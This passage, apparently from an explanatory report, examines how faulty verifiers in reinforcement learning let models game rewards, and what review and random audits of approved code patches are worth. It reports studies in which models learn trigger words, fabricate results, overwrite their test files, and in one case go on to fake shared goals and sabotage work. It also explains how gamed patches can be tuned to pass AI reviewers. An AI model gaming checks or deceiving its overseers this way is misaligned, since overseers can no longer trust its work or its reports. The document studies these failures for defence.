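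When a fifth of the groups receive reversed feedback, the other four-fifths outweigh them, and on average 60% of the learning signal remains. The result is still less certain than the paper's title suggests, because at a 20% error rate the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Reversing the results of individual attempts was more harmful than reversing whole groups. Even at a 10% rate, it lowered the best score by 3.6 points, though this comes from just two runs.

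Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time, so the model had no lasting weakness to learn. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added permanent weaknesses to a verifier for arithmetic problems. One version accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to start with that word and otherwise kept working through the problem, but its progress stalled. Another version accepted any answer containing "python", and the model learned to write a few lines of code and make up the result. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy reached 85.6% with a correct verifier, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

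Neither word had to be common at the start. Training can collapse even when the initial false-accept rate is very low, because the rate rises as the model learns the trigger. When the verifier instead accepted answers close to correct, the false-accept rate approached 100% by about step 50. Nearly every attempt earned the same reward, so the model had nothing left to learn from. Training didn't collapse, though, because a nearly correct answer still requires most of the right arithmetic.

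A model can also fail to exploit a permanent weakness. Gupta and Joshi describe a 2026 study by Zhang in which leaky coding tests raised the training reward without changing accuracy on other problems. The amount of wrong code the tests rewarded did not grow over 800 steps, which suggests that the model was already writing such code before training. But in experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, where models could overwrite the file that tested them, two of the eight learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. At their peak, those two did it in 80% to 90% of attempts.

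### When many tasks accept the same wrong answer

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) propose in *Wrong the Same Way* that the difference between Zhang's result and Khalifa's comes from how many tasks there are on which a verifier accepts the same wrong answer. Whether an error is random doesn't explain the difference, since both verifiers had permanent weaknesses.

In a simple baseline, training makes all accepted outputs more common by the same factor, so the hacked share of those outputs never changes. In the worked example, it would stay at 7% while the pass rate rose. In theory, this happens when a model maximizes its reward minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point.

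Actual training differs from this baseline because the model uses the same parameters for every task. When a trick passes on one task, the update makes the model more likely to try it on others, and if it fails there, the updates from those tasks make it less likely everywhere. As a rough rule, the other tasks reinforce a trick if it passes more often than the model's outputs do overall. A trick that passes 60% of the time becomes more common while the overall pass rate is 40%, and less common once the overall rate exceeds 60%. If a trick works on every task, the other tasks never make it less likely.

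Li and colleagues tested the idea on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer, so the false-accept rate on a fixed set of answers was always the same. They varied only how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

| | Hacked share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 44.1% |
| After training, each wrong answer accepted on one problem | 2.5% | 97.4% |
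| After training, same wrong answer accepted on all 64 | 16.0% | 84.0% |

When every problem had its own copy of the model, so that updates on one problem could not affect another, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer no longer mattered. This is good evidence that shared parameters cause the effect.

The rise from 12.8% to 16.0% is much less certain than the fall to 2.5%. The 16.0% is an average of ten runs, one of which collapsed and ended at 56%. The median was 11%, below the starting value. Larger training steps produced a clear increase, as did a version of the standard algorithm used for language models. But with the largest steps, even a wrong answer accepted on only one problem became more common. The reliable finding is that hacking increases with the number of tasks that share a wrong answer. Whether it ends above or below its starting level depends on the training settings.

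The same mechanism affects which verifier errors to fix first. Li and colleagues started with a verifier that accepted one wrong answer shared by all problems and a separate wrong answer for each problem. They compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors. Removing the shared answer led to 98.7% accuracy, compared with 90.9% for removing the separate ones. With training steps three times as large, the gap grew from 8 points to 38 (plausible range 22 to 55). The verifier's own reward was at least 97% in every case, so it did not reveal the lost accuracy.

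For the patch company, this is another reason to move its tests out of a patch's reach before filling individual gaps in them.

The experiment is too small to settle the wider disagreement. The model had about 100,000 parameters, compared with billions in an ordinary language model, and its answers were only two digits long. Li and colleagues also planted the wrong answers in advance. In real code, two hacks can use the same idea without sharing any text, and nobody has measured how widely such ideas work across tasks in the earlier studies. Khalifa's overwritten test file fits the explanation because that trick works on every task. Zhang's leaks were specific to individual tasks, so the multiplication experiment would predict that training makes them less common, but they stayed about as common as before. Li and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis.

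### False accepts and false rejects in training

For random errors, another percentage point of false accepts lowers J by the same amount as another point of false rejects. Experimental results differ on which is worse. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi report from *Rate or Fate?*, J was 0.3 in both cases, but the final score was 16.0 when most of the errors were false rejects and 14.6 when most were false accepts, compared with 20.8 without errors. However, Arunkumar and colleagues cite a study of school-level math problems by Mitsuhashi and colleagues in which random false rejects did more damage.

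Operators can partly correct for random errors if they know how common they are. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, offer two methods. Their backward correction replaces each reward with

(reward − false-accept rate) / J.

Suppose the false-accept rate is 10% and the false-reject rate is 20%, so J is 0.7. The corrected reward is then 0.9/0.7, or 1.29, for an accepted output and −0.1/0.7, or −0.14, for a rejected one. Correct outputs pass 80% of the time and incorrect ones 10% of the time, so their rewards average exactly 1 and 0 respectively, as they would with a perfect verifier. However, the operator has to know both error rates, and the corrected rewards become erratic when J is small.

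The forward correction needs only the false-reject rate. In this example, it gives accepted outputs a weight of 0.2 and rejected outputs a weight of −0.8. Correct outputs then average 0 and incorrect ones average −0.7, so training still pushes the model in the right direction. To estimate the false-reject rate during training, Cai and colleagues had a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six math benchmarks from 41.1% to 43.1%.

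Neither correction can remove an exploit, because both give every accepted output the same value, whether it is sound or gamed. The error rates they use also become outdated as the model learns. In the worked example, the false-accept rate rises from 5% to 46% by round 4, so a correction based on the original rate would be badly wrong. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either method against an error that a model could learn to trigger. When wrong reference answers followed the model's own mistakes, the forward correction failed even with the true error rates.

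Arunkumar and colleagues provide the best direct comparison of lenient and strict verifiers. To explain why an access-control system had allowed or blocked a request, their models had to cite the facts that determined the decision. The strict verifier penalized explanations for omitting relevant facts and for including irrelevant ones, while the lenient verifier checked only whether the cited facts were sufficient.

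The model learned to satisfy the lenient verifier by citing almost everything. One explanation listed eight facts when three were enough. The lenient verifier's average score reached 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training with the exact verifier raised the true score to 0.87.

Arunkumar and colleagues compared verifiers by how often each preferred the worse of two explanations. For the same amount of ranking error, verifiers that scored too generously did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too harshly. A second set of experiments gave a ratio of 3.2, but with a plausible range of 1.0 to 10.5. The generous verifier also did much less damage there, with losses of 0.02 to 0.10 instead of 0.22. The results support the claim that generous errors are worse, but the patch company shouldn't use 2.3 as its ratio of L to B. No model in the study had more than about 4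 billion parameters.

Some errors did no measurable harm. A verifier with an outdated rule gave scores that were far too low, but it still ranked explanations almost correctly. The training algorithm compares attempts with each other, so lowering all their scores by the same amount does not affect training.

False rejects can also train unwanted behavior. Gupta and Joshi report that when Egashira and colleagues made the verifier reject correct answers written in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese. A model can avoid this kind of error and still solve the problem, but a false accept can remove its incentive to solve the problem at all. An operator should therefore tolerate more false rejects to block an exploit than to remove an equal number of random false accepts.

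### Spread beyond the training task

A trick learned on one task can affect a model's work on others. Arunkumar and colleagues tested their models on 14 real access policies that the models hadn't seen in training. The one trained with the lenient verifier still cited almost every fact. Citing everything happened to score well on these policies, so it had the highest combined accuracy score of any model tested. Someone who checked only that score, the usual summary figure, would have missed the problem.

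In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) report the most serious evidence of wider effects. They gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic had used for real models. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. It sometimes pretended to share its developers' goals, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage work. Ordinary safety training improved its behavior in chat-style conversations, but problems remained when it worked as an agent.

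Three measures worked in that study: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The last measure, called inoculation prompting, stopped the bad behavior from spreading even though the model still learned to cheat. It would not help with the patch company's immediate problem, since the model could still write gamed patches. The experiment made cheating easier for the model to discover by describing it in advance, so it shows that bad behavior can spread this way but not how often it does.

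Hacks can also pass from one model to another through training data. Khalifa and colleagues trained six models on examples written by another model, only 1.2% of which contained hacks. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Removing the hacked examples beforehand prevented this, but finding them required checking true correctness, since the faulty verifier had approved them.

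Other defenses have reduced hacking without eliminating it. In a study by Wu and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi review, a model overwrote its evaluator in 99.9% of attempts. The researchers found an internal pattern associated with shortcuts and reduced the reward for outputs that showed it. Hacking fell to 24.9%, but the model solved only 12% of the problems, up from 1.2%. In another study, retraining judges on known tricks cut the average number of false accepts during training from 655 to 42. A new search then found phrases that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

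A perfect verifier also has to be used often to prevent a collapse. Egashira and colleagues needed one on only every tenth step to turn a stalled run into a delayed one, but on every second step to prevent a collapse. Even then, the model kept producing the trigger.

### What a corrupted training run costs

Suppose each round of training costs the patch company $50,000, and an audit exposes the trick after round 12. The company has spent $600,000 on a model that writes sound patches less often than it did before training. The bill can include several items:

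- **Lost compute.** If the company discards the whole run, it loses the $600,000.
- **Discarded checkpoints.** The company could return to the copy it saved after round 4 and lose only $400,000. But 19% of that copy's approved patches are already gamed, and further training could strengthen the habit again.
- **Retraining.** Repeating all 12 rounds costs another $600,000, plus the cost of repairing the tests. The company shouldn't count both the wasted run and its replacement as losses. It pays for two runs and gets one usable model, so the extra compute costs $600,000. The delay is a separate loss.
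- **Harm after release.** If the company releases the model from round 12 and it writes 100 patches a day, about 350 gamed patches pass in five days. At $20,000 each, they cost $7 million.

The harm after release is more than ten times the cost of the extra compute, even though the company notices within a week. The harm can also occur all at once, because every copy of the model has the same tendency.

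The training studies above measure accuracy, and sometimes computing time, but they don't put a dollar figure on a ruined run or on the harm from releasing a hacked model. Plesner and colleagues report that each of their runs took about 64 hours of H100 chip time, which comes to about $190 at an assumed price of $3 an hour. That figure would be a poor guide to the cost of a large run, since they trained a fairly small model on 374 short problems.

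Published figures for prevention are easier to find. Gupta and Joshi report that an automated process repaired 9 of 11 hackable coding tasks for a total of $3.60. Having a small model recheck rejected answers added 6% to the time for each training step, and combining fixed rules with a model-based verifier added about 26% to total training time. If that 26% applied to the patch company's costs, better verification would add about $156,000 to a $600,000 run. The extra spending would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of repeating the run by at least 26 percentage points. A much smaller reduction would be enough if it also prevented the release of a hacked model.

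## How much review is worth paying for

A company that can't make its gate more accurate can pay people to review what the gate approves. Suppose each review costs c and catches an unsound patch with probability d, before the patch does any damage. If w is the wrongful share, a review prevents wdL of losses on average, so it pays when

w > c / (dL).

If a review costs $100 (c) and catches 80% of wrongful approvals (d), and each wrongful approval costs $20,000 (L), review breaks even when 0.625% of approvals are wrongful. The patch company's share is just below that, at 0.58%. Reviewing all 8,600 approvals would cost $860,000 a month and prevent $800,000 of losses by stopping 40 wrongful approvals. If contributors submit each unsound patch up to ten times, 401 get through and the wrongful share rises to about 4.5%. Reviewing every approval would then cost about $900,000 and prevent $6.4 million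 of losses.

In the first case, the company couldn't reliably tell whether its share of wrongful approvals was above or below the break-even share, because an audit of 300 approvals has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. That matters little, since the wrong choice costs only $60,000 a month. Reviewers' mistakes raise the break-even share slightly. If they reject 2% of sound patches at $200 each, every review costs another $4 and the break-even share becomes 0.65%.

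Reviewing some items can be worth the money even when reviewing the average item is not. In the earlier example, where 1% of items would each cost $1,010,000 if wrongly approved and the rest $10,000, the break-even share is 0.012% for large items and 1.25% for small ones. Reviewing the 86 large approvals costs $8,600 a month and prevents about $400,000 of losses, even if nobody is targeting them.

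The rule also undervalues reviews when many patches share a trick, because finding one copy can expose the rest. Suppose an exploit lets 500 patches through in one month out of ten. Reviewing 67 random patches every month gives a 95% chance of catching a copy when the exploit is present. These reviews cost $6,700 a month and save about $950,000 a month on average, if the company finds the other copies before they do damage. The first few dozen random reviews are therefore worth paying for even when reviewing every patch is not.

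### Referring only the doubtful cases

The usual way to save on review is to send people only the cases where the machine's answer is uncertain. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for this in research on character recognition, published in 1957 and 1970. He assumed that every error costs the same and that referring a case costs a fraction t of that amount. Under his rule, the machine should decide alone only if the probability of its leading answer is at least 1 − t.

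With unequal losses and a reviewer who is always right, the company should refer a patch when its probability p of being sound satisfies

c/B < p < 1 − c/L.

Rejection is cheaper than review below that range, and approval is cheaper than review above it. The range shrinks when reviewers miss problems, because the company pays for the review and still bears some of the loss. The table is based on the assumption that reviewers never reject a sound patch.

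| Cost of a false reject | Refer if the reviewer is always right | Refer if the reviewer catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 50% to 99.5% | 97.6% to 99.4% |
| $2,000 | 5% to 99.5% | 68.3% to 99.4% |

Of the 600 patches that passed only after a rerun, 93.3% were sound. If each false reject costs $200, rejecting all 600 costs $112,000, while reviewing them costs $220,000 ($60,000 in fees and $160,000 for the eight unsound patches that reviewers miss). If each false reject costs $2,000, review is the cheapest option at $220,000, compared with $800,000 for approving them all and $1.12 million for rejecting them all.

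Chow's rule depends on the gate's estimate of p, which gamed patches are designed to raise. Suppose the gate rates 8,000 ordinary patches at 99.9%, and 10 of them are unsound. Contributors then use a trick to get the same rating for 200 gamed patches. The ratings imply about eight unsound patches among the 8,200, so the rule sends none of them to review. There are actually 210, or 2.6%, which is four times the break-even share. The 200 gamed patches cost $4 million. A better uncertainty score won't help if submitters can optimize against it too.

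The company therefore needs to review a random sample of the patches that look safest. For $10,000, it could review 100 of these 8,200 and have an 87% chance of catching at least one bad patch.

### Audits that deter

Random reviews can also stop people from submitting gamed work in the first place. Suppose a gamer gains g if nobody catches them, and loses F, on top of forfeiting the gain, if somebody does. If the company audits a fraction x of approvals, the gamer can expect

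(1 − xd)g − xdF.

This is negative, and gaming doesn't pay, when

x > g / (d(g + F)).

With g at $1,000, F at $9,000 and d at 80%, the company has to audit more than 12.5% of approvals to deter gaming. That costs about $107,000 a month, while catching five false accepts would save only $100,000. But if ten of the 50 false accepts are gamed and the audits deter all ten, the company saves $200,000 on those and another $80,000 by catching four honest mistakes. An operator who judged the audits only by what they caught might cancel them, and the gaming would return.

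The required audit rate depends heavily on F, the penalty for being caught. If submitters are anonymous, someone who is caught can open a new account, so F is zero and the formula requires an audit rate of 1/d. At a detection rate of 80%, that is an impossible 125%, and even if audits caught every gamed result, the company would have to audit every approval. The company could create a penalty by asking contributors to leave a $900 deposit against a $100 payment, which lowers the required rate to 12.5%. But if auditors wrongly flag 2% of the sound patches they audit, an honest contributor loses an average of $2.25 in deposits per patch.

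The required review rate rises with the amount a cheater could gain. A $1,000 patch with the same $900 deposit needs a rate of 66%. No rate is enough to deter a thief who expects $100,000 from access to the payment system, so the company should review every change to that code.

When every false claim is worth the same, the audit rate should be uniform. Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2021) proved this in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* for an agency that gives a benefit to everyone whose score passes a threshold. If the agency audited some suspicious claims less than others, liars would switch to those claims. The only exceptions are claims that can't be false, which it should skip, and claims that can't be true, which it should always audit. Their condition for honesty is the formula above, assuming audits catch every false claim, so a fine of nine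 times the benefit requires a 10% audit rate.

### When audits accuse honest people

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models a firm that chooses its scoring rule and its audits together. In most earlier models of people who adapt to a classifier, the firm can defend against an easily faked feature only by giving it less weight. With audits, the firm can keep a useful feature and deter people from faking it.

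Applicants in this model can fake a feature, really improve, or give up. In one example, acceptance is worth 1 to the applicant and being caught is worth −1, so being caught leaves a faker 2 worse off. Earning a credential costs 0.6, and faking an asset report costs 0.2. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected cost of faking is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant fakes. With a 40% chance, it is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead. The applicant switches at 20%. Without an honest way to qualify, the applicant would keep faking until the chance reached 40%, so the option of earning the credential halves the auditing that this firm needs.

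People also differ in how much they lose when caught. If the firm can set only one audit rate, the best rate usually deters only those with the most to lose, so some remaining gaming doesn't prove that the audits have failed. Auditing one kind of evidence can also lead contributors to fake another. Someone who can fake either a test log or a bug report will stop only if the firm audits both.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that the firm announces its audit rates and keeps to them, that the law or something else caps the penalty, and that the chance of being caught depends on what a person fakes, not on how much. Audits can miss fakes, and in part of the analysis they also flag honest applicants. When they do, accuracy typically peaks at the audit rate that just deters gaming. Beyond that rate, there are no gamers left to deter, so extra audits only flag more honest people, who eventually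 stop applying.

Their simulation shows how the firm's interests can differ from society's. It has 12,000 applicants, each with one real qualification and one feature they can fake. More auditing catches more gamers but also flags more honest applicants, especially those whose scores rely on the fakeable feature. Each time an honest applicant is flagged, the firm loses a good applicant, and the measure of social welfare subtracts a further 0.9 for the harm to that person. The best audit rate is about 0.80 for the firm and about 0.75 for society.

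The direction of that gap is more useful than its size, since it comes from one invented population. The rates are high because penalties are low. When caught, the median applicant loses an acceptance worth 1 and only 0.55 more. With those values and perfect detection, the formula above gives a required rate of about 65%, and the rate is higher for applicants with less to lose.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that a firm that can also choose the penalty will prefer the harshest penalty allowed and as few audits as possible, while society would prefer more audits and milder penalties. They describe the simulation as a finite version of this result, but the simulation and the proof differ on whether the firm or society would audit more, probably because the firm in the simulation can't change the penalties.

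The patch company could face the same temptation. Raising F from $9,000 to $99,000 would cut the required audit rate from 12.5% to 1.25% and the monthly bill from about $107,000 to $11,000. If auditors flag 2% of sound patches, they would accuse about two honest contributors a month instead of 21. But each of those two would lose $99,000, and the company's accounts would include the saving but not those losses.

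### Planning for the worst response

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) takes a more pessimistic view of submitters. In its model, an agency pays different amounts to people in different categories, and anyone can claim to be in a higher-paying one. The agency announces how often it will audit each kind of claim. If several patterns of lying and honesty would be stable, the model assumes people settle on the one that is worst for the agency.

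The assumptions about enforcement are strong: an audit always reveals whether a claim is true, the penalty is at least as large as the payment, and an audit costs no more than the penalty it can bring in. The second assumption fails if a contributor takes the money and disappears.

Under these conditions, everyone entitled to less than some cutoff makes whichever false claim pays best given the risk of an audit, and everyone entitled to more tells the truth. The agency therefore has to compare only a short list of audit policies, and Das and colleagues give a fast method for finding one that is nearly optimal.

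The exact optimum can't always be found. Suppose half of the people are entitled to 1 and half to 2, an audit costs 1, and the penalty for falsely claiming 2 is 4. People entitled to 1 gain by lying if the agency audits fewer than 25% of claims for 2. Just above 25%, everyone is honest and the agency's net benefit is almost 1.875 per person. At exactly 25%, people entitled to 1 neither gain nor lose by lying, so in the worst case they all lie, and the benefit falls to 0.25. The patch company should likewise audit somewhat more than 12.5%, especially as it can only estimate g, F and d.

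An audit budget that is too small can be almost useless. In the same example, if the agency can audit no more than a quarter of people, everyone claiming the higher payment remains a stable outcome under any audit policy. The audits still bring in penalties but deter nobody. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's applicants respond more gradually because they have different amounts to lose.

Das and colleagues also find that adjusting audit rates after seeing the claims gives the agency no advantage, provided penalties don't rise proportionally faster than payments. If nearly everyone is entitled to the top payment, letting the others claim it too can be cheaper than auditing enough to keep everyone honest. In their simulations, the agency's best policy is stricter than society's because a wrongful payment is a loss to the agency but only a transfer of money for society as a whole. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's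 simulation gives the same result for a different reason.

The two papers disagree about harsh penalties. Das and colleagues prove that a higher penalty never hurts the agency or society, because the agency can audit less and get the same behavior. They assume perfect verification, so no honest person is ever penalized. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's result is the better guide for an operator whose auditors sometimes accuse the wrong person.

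### What an AI reviewer catches

A language model can review a patch for a few cents, which changes the break-even calculation. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) compares three Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of the same 90 AI-written patches for Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong and 35 correct according to stricter tests and a later check of the labels. Each model worked at low, medium and high effort, and could run code but not access the internet.

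The last column of the table applies some of the results to the patch company's 8,600 approvals, with the usual $20,000 and $200 losses.

| Reviewer | Wrong patches caught | Correct patches rejected | Model cost per review | Company's monthly saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, high effort | 55% | 6% | $0.12 | $447,000 |
| Opus, medium | 53% | 6% | $0.09 | $429,000 |
| Sonnet, high | 51% | 9% | $0.05 | $362,000 |
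| Haiku, high | 49% | 11% | $0.01 | $295,000 |
| Haiku, low | 22% | 6% | $0.002 | $120,000 |

All of these reviewers save money even though none of them is good, while the $100 human reviewer who catches 80% loses $60,000. The main cost is false alarms. With Opus at medium effort, the company would pay about $800 a month for the model and $98,000 for the sound patches it rejected. The $98,000 is uncertain because it is based on two mistakes in 35 reviews. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 19%, which would more than triple the cost of false alarms but still leave the company ahead.

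The catch rates are also uncertain. A model rechecked the 55 wrong patches and classified the tested behavior as clearly required by the original issue in only six cases and as not required in 32. Some of the apparent misses may therefore have been correct approvals. Shen and Zhang work for Trust My Bot, whose coding tool uses this kind of review, but they published their data and planned the Opus part of the study in advance.

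Reviews at higher effort usually caught more wrong patches, but the cost of each extra catch depends on how rare wrong patches are. Moving Opus from medium to high effort caught one more of the 55 wrong patches and cost $2.30 more, in a sample where most patches were wrong. At the company's wrongful share, the same step would cost about $240 per extra catch. That is still cheap next to a $20,000 loss if the improvement is real, but one extra catch is too little evidence to establish that.

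The lowest setting had a weakness similar to that of Chow's rule. Opus skipped its reasoning step in 18 of its 90 low-effort reviews. It approved the patch in all 18, and six of those patches were wrong. Anthropic says the model can skip this step at lower effort when a problem seems simple. A flawed patch that looks simple could therefore pass both the gate and the review.

The patches in this study were ordinary mistakes, and gamed ones would probably pass review more often. A contributor can buy the same nine-cent review, rewrite the patch until it passes, and only then submit it. The verdict is unlikely to change after submission, since none of the 20 reviews that Shen and colleagues repeated at high effort came out differently. They also cite a study in which a model judge was right only 55.4% of the time about security patches built to deceive.

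An AI reviewer is therefore a useful filter for honest mistakes. After a review by Opus at medium effort, the company's share of wrongful approvals would fall to about 0.3%, less than half the share at which a $100 human review breaks even, so people's time would be better used on valuable items and random audits.

### Human reviewers under load

The 80% in these calculations is an assumption, and recent studies of AI-written code give reasons to doubt it. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, its technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. (A pull request is a proposed change that awaits review.) The company met the goal in ten months. By then, each reviewer was handling about twice as many requests, automated tools reviewed more of them than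 people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment.

The share of changes the company later reversed and the number of fixes after merging both stayed flat. This might mean that the lost attention had been catching few faults, or that the automated reviewers made up for it. It might also mean that nobody had found the faults yet, especially any shaped to pass review. He and colleagues measured workload and comments, not the share of faults reviewers caught, so their data can't show which explanation is right.

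The pattern extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human comments per thousand lines of code have fallen by roughly half since early 2024, for code with and without signs of AI use. Its data cover between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. The paper presents the fall as a hint that reviewers are paying less attention. Longer changes could explain part of it, because the rate halves when a reviewer writes the same number of comments on twice as much code.

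In a survey of 239 reviewers for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), which also has 239 respondents and may use the same survey, reviewers ranked eight review activities by time spent. Writing feedback ranked 0.81 places lower for AI-written pull requests than for human-written ones. This doesn't necessarily mean worse review if reviewers spend the time checking the code instead.

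Reviewers' trust in the automated checks is harder to measure than their workload. A reviewer who knows that the tests and an AI reviewer have both approved a patch has less reason to look closely, and at the company's wrongful share they would read about 170 approved patches for every unsound one. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by people with AI help were closed without any explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got their changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members. The paper suggests that many of these were easy tasks, so light review may have been sensible, but light review of easy tasks also gives anyone trying to game the gate a reason to make a patch look easy.

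*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 82% of its 2,590 respondents had used AI to review code, but its results don't support the idea that AI eliminates the difficulty of keeping up with reviews. Interviews suggested that heavy workloads lead people to adopt the tools, so we can't tell from the survey whether those reviewers would have struggled more without them.

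Faster review can be worthwhile, because the break-even share depends on the ratio of c to d. Suppose the patch company's reviewers spend half as long on each patch, so c falls to $50. If they still catch 50% of unsound patches, the break-even share falls from 0.625% to 0.5%, and reviewing every approval becomes worthwhile. If they catch only 30%, the break-even share rises to 0.83%.

The expensive mistake is failing to notice a change in d, the detection rate. At a 12.5% audit rate and a detection rate of 80%, a gamer who stands to gain $1,000 per patch breaks even on average. If overworked reviewers catch only half of the gamed patches they review, the same gamer makes an average of $375 per patch. The company would have to raise its audit rate to 20% to deter them again, which would give the same reviewers more to read. It should test reviewers with planted bad patches under their normal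 workload, because testing on a quiet day would overestimate d.
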